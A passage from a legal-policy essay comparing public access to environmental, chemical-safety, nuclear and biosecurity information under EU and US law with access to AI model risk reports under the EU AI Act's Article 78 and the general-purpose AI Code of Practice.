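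In the other case, *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), four members of the European Parliament had asked in March 2016 for all the documents used in EFSA's review, including about 1,500 studies. EFSA asked them to be more specific, and they limited the request to work on cancer, which left 182 studies, 100 of them already public. EFSA then had to consult the owners of the rest, and it decided in October, almost seven months after the original request. Applying the case-by-case rule takes a lot of time and work when a request covers a whole scientific file.

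EFSA's decision covered 75 unpublished studies. EFSA released their raw data and their findings in tables and figures, but withheld the sections on materials, experimental conditions and methods, as well as those on results and discussion. It argued that the released parts were enough for scientific scrutiny. The politicians took EFSA to court over the 12 studies they considered most crucial, all of them long-term experiments on rats and mice. Monsanto and another pesticide company, Cheminova, intervened on EFSA's side.

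EFSA's best argument was that the 2016 rulings of the Court of Justice had excluded tests at unrealistic doses, and the laboratories had fed the animals much larger doses than people would encounter in normal use. The General Court replied that the purpose of the studies mattered more than their conditions. The studies were meant to establish whether glyphosate causes cancer in people, and glyphosate was already present in plants, water and food. The court pointed out that if the experiments had nothing to do with real exposure, EFSA would have cleared glyphosate on purely hypothetical data.

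On 7 March 2019 the court annulled EFSA's refusals in both cases. It also rejected EFSA's argument that people could check the assessment using material that was already public. An applicant does not have to prove that she needs information if it relates to emissions.

This reasoning is persuasive for glyphosate, but it leaves fairly little to separate foreseeable emissions from hypothetical ones, because nearly every pesticide safety study is ultimately meant to find out what the product will do in use. A company can still protect a test of an overdose that nobody expects to occur, or composition data of the kind at issue in 2018, but it will struggle to protect the methods of a study that helped to get its product approved. EFSA told FoodNavigator (*EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies*, 2019) that the outcome was important because it gave EFSA and others "orientation"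 on public access.

Other authorities have been slower to follow. Hafen describes a Compliance Committee case about the insecticide chlorpyrifos, in which Sweden's chemicals agency and two courts refused requests for information. In draft findings of July 2025, the Committee criticised the Swedish authorities for reading the exceptions too broadly and for failing to explain their refusal properly. Across all subjects, the Commission refused just over 20% of requests in 2024 and granted partial access in another 47%, according to Hafen. These figures do not show how often it refused environmental requests, but commercial interests were among the exceptions it used most.

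### Publication without a request

A basic weakness of the right to request documents is that applicants can win too late to influence the decision the documents concern. The four politicians received their judgment three years after they wrote to EFSA, and the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017, while the case was still pending.

Regulation 2019/1381, which the EU adopted in June 2019, requires EFSA to publish the studies supporting a company's application for approval early in the assessment, without waiting for a request. EFSA must also ask the public whether other relevant data exist. The regulation covers products that EFSA assesses, including pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. The Commission had proposed it in April 2018, after more than a million people signed a citizens' initiative against glyphosate, so the March rulings did not prompt it.

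A company that wants to keep information confidential must submit a complete version of its file and another for publication. For each item it removes from the published version, it must give a verifiable justification and show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. It can remove only listed kinds of information, such as the manufacturing process, commercial links and business strategy. The manufacturing process is not protected where it is relevant to the assessment of safety. The authority responsible for the file then accepts or rejects each claim.

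The regulation also addresses the concern that a rival will use an expensive study for free. Copyright still applies after publication, as do the separate rules that stop a competitor from relying on somebody else's data to get its own product approved. The company loses the secrecy of the study but keeps much of its commercial value. This protection is weaker outside the EU, where a competitor may be able to use the published data under another country's rules.

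The regulation has applied since March 2021. It also requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission, which makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result out of an application. It is less clear how far publication has improved EFSA's conclusions or discouraged companies from developing new products. Errors that outside scientists found in time for EFSA to correct them, or products that companies abandoned because they could not keep the data secret, would be better evidence of these effects than the number of studies online.

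## Security as a reason for secrecy, 1999 to 2017

The companies in the pesticide cases wanted to keep data from their competitors. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations also worry about saboteurs. Under a separate exception in Article 4(4)(b) of the Aarhus Convention, an authority may refuse a request for environmental information if disclosure would adversely affect international relations, national defence or public security.

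The Convention does not define public security. Its public security exception has the same limits as the one for commercial confidentiality, but under the EU directive on environmental information, a security risk can sometimes justify withholding even emissions data.

Residents and attackers often want the same facts. A school near a chemical plant needs to know how far a chlorine cloud could travel so that it can plan an evacuation, and someone choosing which plant to attack would want the same figure.

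### Chemical sites in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin cloud in 1976, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The public must have permanent access, including online, to each site's operator name, a simple explanation of what the site does, the hazards of its substances, and how people will be warned. For the sites with the largest quantities, this information must also summarise the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. People who could be affected by an accident at one of these larger sites must receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to request them. Anyone may also request the larger site's full safety report and its inventory of dangerous substances.

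Article 22, *Access to information and confidentiality*, lets an authority refuse information only where the general directive on environmental information would allow it, so the public security exception and the duty to weigh each case both apply. The authority can withhold parts of the safety report or inventory on those grounds, either at the operator's request or on its own initiative. The operator must then supply an amended version for the public. For a safety report this may be a non-technical summary, but it must still describe the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on health and the environment in general terms. An applicant who thinks the authority has withheld too much can seek a review.

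### The American reading rooms

In 1999, the United States had a much more public argument about accident scenarios. The Clean Air Act required over 15,000 facilities to write risk management plans, which included the expected consequences of a worst-case chemical release. Congress had said the plans should be public, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed an electronic form to put them on the internet. According to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for American targets.

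The EPA posted the plans without the worst-case sections. But anyone could still request those sections in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and post them online. On 5 August 1999, the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the sections from such requests for at least a year. In that time the government had to assess the terrorism risk of posting the data and the safety benefits of disclosing it, and then write a permanent rule.

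The benefits assessment relied on experience with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of factories' chemical emissions. Factories that the press had labelled the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than others. Industry critics attributed the cuts to regulation and economics, and the worst polluters may also have had the most room to improve. The agencies accepted that other factors had contributed, but pointed out that even factories with fairly low emissions made larger cuts if they had received bad press. This is decent evidence that publicity influences companies, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing worst-case scenarios, which describe accidents that have not happened.

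The risk assessment found that an attacker would benefit most from knowing how far a chemical could travel, how many people were within that distance and what kinds of buildings were there. Several commenters replied that people could already calculate similar figures from public sources. The agencies agreed, but said this took effort and skill, and that no comparable national collection existed online. Their main concern was a searchable database in which somebody could compare thousands of plants without speaking to anyone.

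One commenter observed that accidents were causing casualties, while the government could not cite any successful terrorist attack on an American industrial facility. The agencies cited two foiled plots and said they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths each option would prevent or cause. They argued that a deliberate release could be far worse than a typical accident, and that posting the data would raise the risk immediately while the safety benefits would take time. Another commenter asked whether baseball schedules and stadium capacities were equally dangerous. The agencies answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can become a weapon. Their answer gives a good reason to worry about chemical plants, but it does not show how much the database would have helped an attacker who could already find a large plant on a map.

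The final rule of August 2000 set up at least 50 federal reading rooms. The EPA and Department of Justice leaflet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explains how they worked. Visitors had to show photo identification and sign in. They could then read the worst-case data for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, as well as for facilities that could affect the area where they lived or worked. They could take handwritten notes but could not mechanically copy or remove the pages. The agencies knew that people might post their notes online, but considered this less dangerous because notes lack the authority of a government document and are slow to compile into a database.

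Less sensitive items could go online, including the chemical's concentration and physical state, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. People could also enter an address on a website to find out whether an accident at some facility might affect it, but not which facility. EHS Today's *Proposed Rule on Off-Site Consequences Information Attacked by Public Interest Groups* reported that critics at a hearing on the proposed rule had complained that this would be useless to most residents, while the chemical manufacturers' association had no problem with the proposal.

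The restrictions had deliberate gaps. Companies could publish their own scenarios, and by August 2000 about 1,000 facilities had told the EPA that they had made theirs available without restriction. Local officials could pass on the figures for a plant as long as they did not use the format of the official form or database. The law therefore protected the national collection much more than the individual facts in it. It also provided for access by qualified researchers, although the agencies were still working out the arrangements when they issued the rule.

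Few people have used the reading rooms. The EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports 76 visits to the 55 federal rooms from 2016 to 2018, down from 227 in the previous period, and about ten a year after that. The state and local agencies that the EPA contacted could not recall any visits. The pandemic disrupted the rooms in 2020, but use had already fallen sharply, and the EPA thought a public website had made most visits unnecessary. The address search received 349 enquiries in 2019, very few for a country the size of the United States but far more than the number of visits. People seem more willing to search from home than to make an appointment and show identification.

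It is harder to tell whether the restrictions prevented any harm. The EPA never put the full worst-case data online, so nobody can compare the number of attacks with and without it. In 2003 the agency proposed removing the worst-case details from the plans' summaries too, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003). The reading rooms were still open in July 2026, but the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* showed that the online tool for the rest of the plans was offline while the agency considered changes.

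### Slovakia's list of nuclear secrets

Slovakia's nuclear regulator had an internal directive listing kinds of "sensitive information" that staff had to remove from documents before the public could see them. In case ACCC/C/2013/89, the Compliance Committee examined the directive after a complaint about Units 3 and 4 of the Mochovce nuclear power plant.

In its findings of June 2017, quoted by Landmark Chambers, the Committee held that the directive put Slovakia in breach of two provisions of the Convention: Article 4(4), on requests for information, and Article 6(6), on the documents that people must be able to see when they take part in a decision. It found that the list left officials no discretion to release anything on it. Some of the items were environmental information, including information about radioactive waste, chemicals and the facilities that supply a plant with raw water.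 Information on radioactive waste could also relate to emissions. The directive did not tell officials to interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly or to consider the public interest.

The Committee accepted that Slovak officials could refuse information on security grounds, but they had to consider the actual request first. It did not say that Slovakia had to publish its reactor plans. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) states that such findings bind the parties once the Meeting of the Parties has endorsed them. The Slovak regulator later argued in court that the Convention and the Committee's opinions provided no binding, enforceable framework.

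That court case shows that an individual examination may change little. In August 2017 the Austrian environmental group GLOBAL 2000 asked the regulator for unredacted pages about Mochovce's fire-water pumps, wastewater, radioactive waste and system for supplying coolant in a severe accident. The group cited the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami disabled the cooling pumps, and argued that the public should be able to judge how well Mochovce's backups would work. The regulator released the tables on radioactive waste and part of the section on wastewater, but refused the rest. When the group appealed, the regulator confirmed the refusal in a 122-page decision that described how an attacker could misuse each item. Knowing a system's earthquake rating, for example, would help an attacker estimate how robust it was.

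GLOBAL 2000 called this a blanket refusal, because the regulator had given the same reasons for item after item. The Regional Court in Bratislava (2023) disagreed and upheld the decision. It also held that the locations, technical parameters and earthquake ratings of equipment were not environmental information. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of the Committee, which treated information about a plant's raw-water facilities as environmental. Whether a cooling system can survive an earthquake affects how much radioactive material might escape.

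The regulator had also argued to the court that the public interest could not be compelling, because only five people came to inspect the plant's documents in the three and a half months they were available. The American reading rooms had few visitors too, but low attendance does not show that disclosure is worthless in either case. One engineer who spots a badly placed pump can benefit everybody who lives near the plant, and she is less likely to come if the relevant pages are redacted.

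The Nuclear Regulatory Authority of the Slovak Republic has since rewritten its rules. Its *Directive on Identification and Removal of Sensitive Information from Documents* (2021) tells staff to consider each request individually, and to disclose emissions data and the amount and composition of radioactive waste. It still lists many categories as sensitive, from risk analyses to the security guards' holiday plans and meal-voucher records. The regulator reasons that an attacker can combine facts that are harmless separately. The FBI had a similar concern about a national database. This concern is sensible for large collections, but when applied to individual facts it has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be the one an attacker lacks.

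### The bird flu papers

In the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu virus, the scientists who produced the information wanted to publish it. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of the confirmed human cases had been fatal. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

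In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it was preparing a way to share the full papers with people who had a legitimate need for them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research. The pause lasted about a year in the end.

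At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group made up largely of flu experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought laboratories in affected countries could use the genetic findings to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system to decide who would receive the missing details and stop those people from passing them on. US export controls were another obstacle, because research is generally exempt only if its authors are free to publish it.

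The advisory board reversed its position at the end of March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board thought the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to misuse the research, and it had heard more about their value for monitoring the virus. Fouchier had made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The US government had also just issued a new policy on overseeing dangerous research. Fouchier still needed a Dutch government export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied for it under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

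The reversal does not prove that redaction can never work for dangerous research, because the board had changed its mind about the danger as well as the remedy. Redaction also came very late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

### Four ways to control access

Full publication lets people whom no official would have thought to consult check the work. But nobody can undo publication, so the case for it is strongest where the document gives an attacker little practical help.

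Redaction keeps most of a document open to everyone. It works well when most readers don't need the dangerous details, such as a guard's shifts, but badly when outsiders need them to check the conclusion. GLOBAL 2000 could not assess Mochovce's cooling system without the system's earthquake ratings, and a laboratory cannot look for mutations that a journal has removed from a paper. Redacting an AI company's account of how it protects a model from theft could pose the same problem.

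Supervised reading lets people see the full text but makes it hard to copy or search in bulk. It protects a collection of files on 15,000 plants better than it protects a single file, because someone who has already chosen a target may need only one visit. Most of the burden falls on ordinary readers, who have to travel and identify themselves.

Giving the full text only to vetted recipients can bring in experts who know what to look for, but an authority that chooses these experts may leave out its more awkward critics. The flu dispute suggests that the selection system has to exist before an urgent case arises.

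An authority can combine these methods. Under the American rule, some items were available online and the rest in reading rooms, while officials received the full data. Seveso III requires a public version of the safety report even when the authority withholds parts of it.

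## The AI Act's confidentiality rule, 2021 to 2024

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, EU law already required authorities to examine requests for environmental files one by one. The AI Act does not require this for files on AI models. Article 78 requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of what it learns from companies, but "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001 on access to documents.

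### From Article 70 to Article 78

The rule began as Article 70 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. It imposed a duty of confidentiality on national authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that check some high-risk AI systems before sale), but not on the Commission itself. This made sense at the time because the proposal left most enforcement to national authorities and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

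Both lawmaking institutions then widened the duty. In December 2022 the national governments, meeting in the Council, extended it to the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They also added protection for classified information and the words "in accordance with Union or national law". The Parliament's amendments of June 2023, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), also covered the Commission and added a duty to request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

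The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains a negotiating table from September 2023 that sets these versions beside a merged text very close to today's Article 78. The negotiators had provisionally agreed most of that text while the rules for general-purpose models were still open, so they did not yet know what the developers of such models would have to report.

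None of the versions in the table mentions the access-to-documents regulation or gives the public a right to see any document. The Model Report did not exist until 2025, so these omissions do not show that lawmakers had decided to keep Model Reports from the public.

The institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The Official Journal text of the EU AI Act's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from 2 August 2025. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date in its copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, but its banner above the EU AI Act's *Article 78* wrongly gives 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act. The earlier date means that Article 78 also covers Model Reports that companies sent in the year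 before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

### What Article 78 protects

Paragraph 1 names five interests that authorities must protect:

- companies' intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
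- classified information

The words "in particular" precede the list, so it is not exhaustive. Article 53(7) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies Article 78 to anything authorities obtain under the basic duties of providers of general-purpose models. Article 55(3) does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk, the duties that a Model Report documents.

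Authorities must respect confidentiality "in such a manner as to protect" the listed interests, so there is little basis for withholding a sentence of a Model Report whose disclosure would harm none of them, such as one giving the model's launch date. Recital 167, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the rule's purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

The phrase "in accordance with Union or national law" matters most to someone who wants to read a report. She could argue that the access-to-documents regulation is Union law, so Article 78 leaves her right of access intact. The Commission could reply that the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy is Union law too. Her reading seems better, because lawmakers who wanted to exclude the regulation could have written that into the Act. But even on her reading, her request could still be refused under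 the regulation's own exceptions.

The duty to protect trade secrets does not extend to the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. These include revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom. In the directive, Article 5 is a defence for people whom a company sues. If a company falsified the test results in a Model Report and an official exposed this, the official could argue that trade secret protection did not cover the disclosure. However, the exception would not apply to the other four interests, and it does not entitle anyone to request the report.

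Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk "posed by AI systems" and for exercising their powers. They must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The AI Office has good reason to keep a Model Report while the model is in use, but a historian who requests the report ten years later may find that the Commission has deleted it.

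In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, objects that Article 78 makes regulators prove they need information while companies can claim secrecy with little evidence. He would give companies 30 days to substantiate such claims. This problem would arise mainly when the AI Office has to demand documents. It is less serious for Model Reports, which companies that follow the Code send without being asked. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as providing that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, but the final text has no such clause.

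Paragraph 3 mostly concerns information that national authorities share with each other or with the Commission, and the files of police and immigration authorities. It matters little for a Model Report, which goes straight to the AI Office.

Paragraph 4 of Article 78 preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. If a Model Report revealed an urgent danger, the article would not stop the AI Office from warning hospitals or the public. But its officials would decide whether to warn anyone and how much to say, and people outside the Commission could not check whether they had overlooked something.

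Paragraph 5 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately, so a foreign regulator could read a report that people in the EU cannot.

### What the Act makes public

The Act does require some information about general-purpose models to be made public. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Experts on the AI Office's scientific panel must publish declarations of interests.

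A reader can learn from these sources that a model is on the systemic-risk list and roughly what data the company trained it on, but not which dangers the company found or why it considered them acceptable. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act does not require them to publish the reports. Providers also give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and give companies that build on the model a version for their own use.

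The Act makes more information public about some AI systems. It creates a public database of high-risk systems, which was already in the 2021 proposal, but the database does not include general-purpose models. Some developers choose to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under an open-source licence, but the weights do not show how the developer judged the risks.

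### Requesting a Model Report

Suppose a journalist in Lisbon wants to know why a company considered its new model safe enough to launch, and she asks the Commission for the Model Report. The access-to-documents regulation covers documents that an institution has received as well as those it has written. Any EU citizen or resident may apply without giving a reason. If the company only let officials read the report on the company's own server, the Commission might say that it holds no report, but it could not say so if it had a copy in its files.

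The Commission has 15 working days to reply after registering a request, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. For example, Schmalenberger (2025), in *AI Act presentation*, asked for a much less sensitive document, a set of slides on how the AI Act fits with other EU laws. The Commission registered the request on 12 September 2025, extended the deadline on 3 October because it had to consult several departments, and then released the slides.

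The Commission would also have to consult the company about a Model Report, unless it was already clear whether the report should be disclosed. The company can object to particular passages or to the whole report, but the Commission makes the decision.

The regulation's exception for public security has no public-interest test, so if the Commission shows that releasing a passage would undermine public security, it must refuse, however useful the passage might be to others. The EU courts give the Commission wide discretion in judging the danger, but the danger must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The Aarhus Convention has no such absolute exception.

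The exceptions for commercial interests and for inspections, investigations and audits do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The emissions rule would automatically override the commercial exception for any part of the report it covered.

A Model Report would probably raise several exceptions at once. The last column gives likely results, because no general rule settles them.

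| Passage | Exception the Commission might use | Can the public interest override it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that got the model to explain how to make a chemical weapon | Public security | No | Refusal |
| How the company protects the weights from theft | Public security and commercial interests | Only the commercial exception | Refusal of most details |
| A cheaper training method | Commercial interests | Yes | Refusal, unless the method is central to a serious risk |
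| Why the company accepts the remaining risk | Commercial interests, and investigations if one is open | Yes | Release of a good part |
| Names of junior staff who ran the tests | Personal data | No | Refusal |

The Commission must release whatever the exceptions do not cover, so the journalist might get the company's reasoning without the prompts. That would answer some of her questions, but she could not check whether the tests were hard enough.

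If she is unhappy with the answer, she has 15 working days to request a review by filing what the regulation calls a confirmatory application. The Commission's central secretariat handles the review, so the department that refused her does not judge its own decision. The secretariat again has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more. If everyone uses all their time, she will have a final answer after 15 weeks. If the Commission misses the last deadline, its silence counts as a refusal.

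She can then take the Commission to the General Court, normally within two months, or complain to the European Ombudsman. The court can annul a refusal, after which the Commission has to decide again. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, and the Ombudsman's staff can inspect the document, but the Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to release it. Complaining also does not extend the deadline for going to court.

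The Commission grants access more often than this list of obstacles might suggest. It received 6,434 initial applications in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026). It released 28.5% of the requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused access to 22.8%. Personal data accounted for more than half of the exceptions it used at this stage, so some partial releases may have withheld little more than names. Commercial interests made up 13.9% of the exceptions, investigations 8% and public security 6.1%.

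Applicants who asked the Commission to review its first answer often got more access. The Commission upheld that answer for 34.3% of documents, granted wider partial access to 46.3% and released 19.5% in full. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so these figures may not reflect the journalist's chances. The exception for investigations made up 21.5% of those cited at this stage, a far larger share than in first replies.

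Few disputes reach court. In 2025, the General Court ruled on six such cases against the Commission and annulled the Commission's decision at least partly in five. The *New York Times* and one of its journalists brought one of these cases in 2023 and received a judgment in May 2025. In that time, a company could have replaced the model in a disputed report several times.

### The request for X's risk report

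A close precedent for the Lisbon request is a journalist's request in September 2023 for the social network X's first risk report. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission a report. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) describes what followed the journalist's request.

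The Commission refused the journalist's request in November 2023, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened a formal investigation of X, partly because of what the report contained. Its final refusal, in June 2024, cited the investigation as well, even though the journalist had applied before it began. The Commission also relied on a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse access to a whole class of documents without examining each one.

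X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last day the law allowed, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing. A year later the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission examine the full report and release as much as possible. The Commission declined, and she closed the case with a finding of maladministration on 7 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request.

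The Commission had argued that if X did not reply to a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves what was sensitive. Anjinho answered that, by this reasoning, no document from an outside company could ever be released. The Commission also called the journalist's wish to scrutinise X's compliance a private interest. Anjinho rejected this too, citing the fast development of AI tools as one reason the public needs timely information about platforms' risks.

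Another applicant's request, *X's DSA risk assessment*, compared the document to a health inspector's report on a restaurant. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector works for the public, while X wrote its own report. If anything, outside readers are more necessary when a company assesses itself.

### Could the Commission presume that Model Reports are confidential?

The EU courts have accepted general presumptions for several kinds of file. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists files on state aid, mergers, alleged breaches of EU law by governments, and ongoing anti-fraud investigations. The laws behind these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and bind the Commission to secrecy. The courts reasoned that general access requests would interfere with these restrictions and undermine the investigations.

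Two competition cases best support the Commission's position. In *Commission v Agrofert Holding*, in 2012, the Court of Justice accepted a presumption against disclosing documents that the Commission and companies exchange during merger reviews. In *Commission v EnBW*, in 2014, it accepted one for cartel files. EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the file on a cartel among makers of electrical switchgear so that it could claim damages. The Court held that an applicant seeking damages must show why it needs particular documents.

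The Commission could say that the AI Office also investigates companies, can seek fines and depends on sensitive information that companies are reluctant to share. Article 78 binds it to confidentiality much as competition law does. It would also have an argument it lacked in the dispute over X, where the Ombudsman relied heavily on the requirement that platforms publish their risk reports, with redactions. The AI Act does not require anyone to publish a Model Report, so a company has more reason to expect the report to stay confidential.

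The argument against a general presumption of confidentiality starts with a dispute over medicines. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency*, a company tried to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a clinical study report on a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, arguing that such reports were confidential as a class. The General Court disagreed in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2020. A company that objects to disclosure must identify the harmful passages and explain how their release would damage it.

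A clinical study report resembles a Model Report more than a cartel file does. The company produces evidence about the safety of its own product and gives it to a regulator, usually without anyone suspecting it of breaking the law. But the Court of Justice decided the appeal on fairly narrow grounds. It held that an institution may apply a presumption, but may always examine a document individually instead. The judgment therefore does more to protect a regulator that wants to disclose a document than to help an applicant whose regulator refuses. Medicines law also makes more provision for publishing safety data than the AI Act does.

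*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) shows that a public interest can defeat a commercial objection. Two non-profit organisations requested European technical standards on toy safety, which standards bodies sell under copyright. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards were part of EU law and people must be able to know the law. A Model Report is not law, so an applicant would need to show a different public interest, probably in understanding a danger that could affect millions of people. The judgment concerned the override and did not rule out presumptions against disclosure for other kinds of document.

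Gauci also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice required authorities or courts to weigh trade secrets case by case against a person's right to an explanation of an automated credit decision. This principle would help the journalist in Lisbon, but the case concerned a person's right to information about herself.

In 2024 the Commission also tried to settle such questions in advance by changing its internal rules to list kinds of document that it presumes confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that the rules extend this presumption to Digital Services Act proceedings without citing a supporting court ruling. The Commission invoked the rules in the dispute over X, but it cannot narrow a right in an EU regulation by amending its own procedures, and the courts will make the final decision.

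The answer may depend on when someone requests the report. A Model Report submitted routinely looks like the evidence in the medicines case, and the Commission should have to read it before refusing to release it. Once the AI Office has opened an investigation and added the report to the file, the comparison with cartel cases becomes much stronger, especially since Regulation 2026/1755 now governs who may see such files. An applicant can still rebut a presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest requires disclosure, but she would have to do so without having read the report.

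## The Code of Practice and its public summaries, 2024 to 2025

A journalist does not need to ask the Commission for a Model Report that the company has already published. The Code of Practice determines when its signatories must publish anything about a model's risks. Three revisions to that requirement between November 2024 and July 2025 each gave companies more freedom to keep their reports private.

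### Who took part in the drafting

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants at the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, after which the work moved to four working groups. A general consultation that closed the same month drew 427 submissions. Surveys on the first and second drafts drew another 354 and 336 submissions, according to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

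Anyone could read the drafts, but only registered participants could answer the surveys. The form for the first draft, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed one response per organisation. Participants had until noon on 28 November, ten working days after the draft came out. The Aarhus Convention did not apply to the Code, but in the Lithuanian landfill case its Compliance Committee had found ten working days too short for the public to study the documents. Answers about systemic risk were limited to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, while answers about transparency and copyright could be four times as long. Participants with more to say could upload a document at the end.

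The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, which makes it hard to compare what each company requested with what it got. In December 2025 a researcher used the access-to-documents regulation to ask for the responses and other records of the drafting. The Commission asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents.

Model developers also had their own workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. For the third draft, the European Commission again offered dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of national governments. It said the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on the models to additional workshops. The drafters had a practical reason to talk to developers, since a voluntary code achieves little if developers refuse to sign it. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl,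 two groups that track corporate lobbying, complained in spring 2025 that the process gave large technology companies privileged access.

Developers had less reason to complain about access. Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register object to what the Code would require and do not mention how companies could take part. The earlier one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, warns that detailed technical documentation could expose trade secrets and create information hazards. It also objects to assessing every six months whether a company's Framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The chairs dropped the six-monthly schedule in the next draft and noted that providers in particular had complained about the paperwork.

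Industry did not get everything it wanted. The later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation from the four risks that every company must assess, but it remains on the list. The chairs also tripled the time for which companies would have to keep records of serious incidents, to 36 months, after participants called 12 months too short. These examples show that developers influenced the text, but not that their influence came from the workshops.

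### No consultation on individual models

The Aarhus Convention has separate articles for public participation in decisions about individual projects and in the writing of general rules. Article 6 gives the public concerned a right to comment on a particular project, such as an industrial plant or motorway. Under Article 8, which covers binding rules of general application, governments need only strive for effective participation. The drafting of the Code resembled the Article 8 procedure, but the Code contains nothing like Article 6, since a company does not have to consult anyone about a particular model before releasing it.

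Comments on general rules cannot replace comments on individual reports. In the example of the chemical plant, the resident objected to wind data from the wrong side of a ridge, a mistake she could not have found by reading the EIA Directive. Similarly, nobody could have found a badly designed test for a 2026 model by reading a 2024 draft of the Code.

Recital (e) of the safety and security chapter comes closest to addressing this. Signatories recognise there that they should involve civil society, academics and other interested groups, expert or lay, when they try to understand a model's effects. But a recital states a principle, not a commitment, and this one does not specify when a company should involve these people, what they should be able to read or whether anyone has to answer them. The Model Report must state whether outside input informed the decision to release the model, and a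 company can meet that requirement by stating that none did.

Article 19 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the EU has signed, is similarly loose. Each party is to seek to ensure that important questions about AI systems receive public discussion and consultation "as appropriate". A government could satisfy this with a broad debate on AI policy, and the article gives nobody a right to see or comment on a company's risk assessment.

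### What a Model Report contains

Samwald and colleagues set out the contents of a Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and the minimum contents of a public summary in Measure 10.2. The table compares the two.

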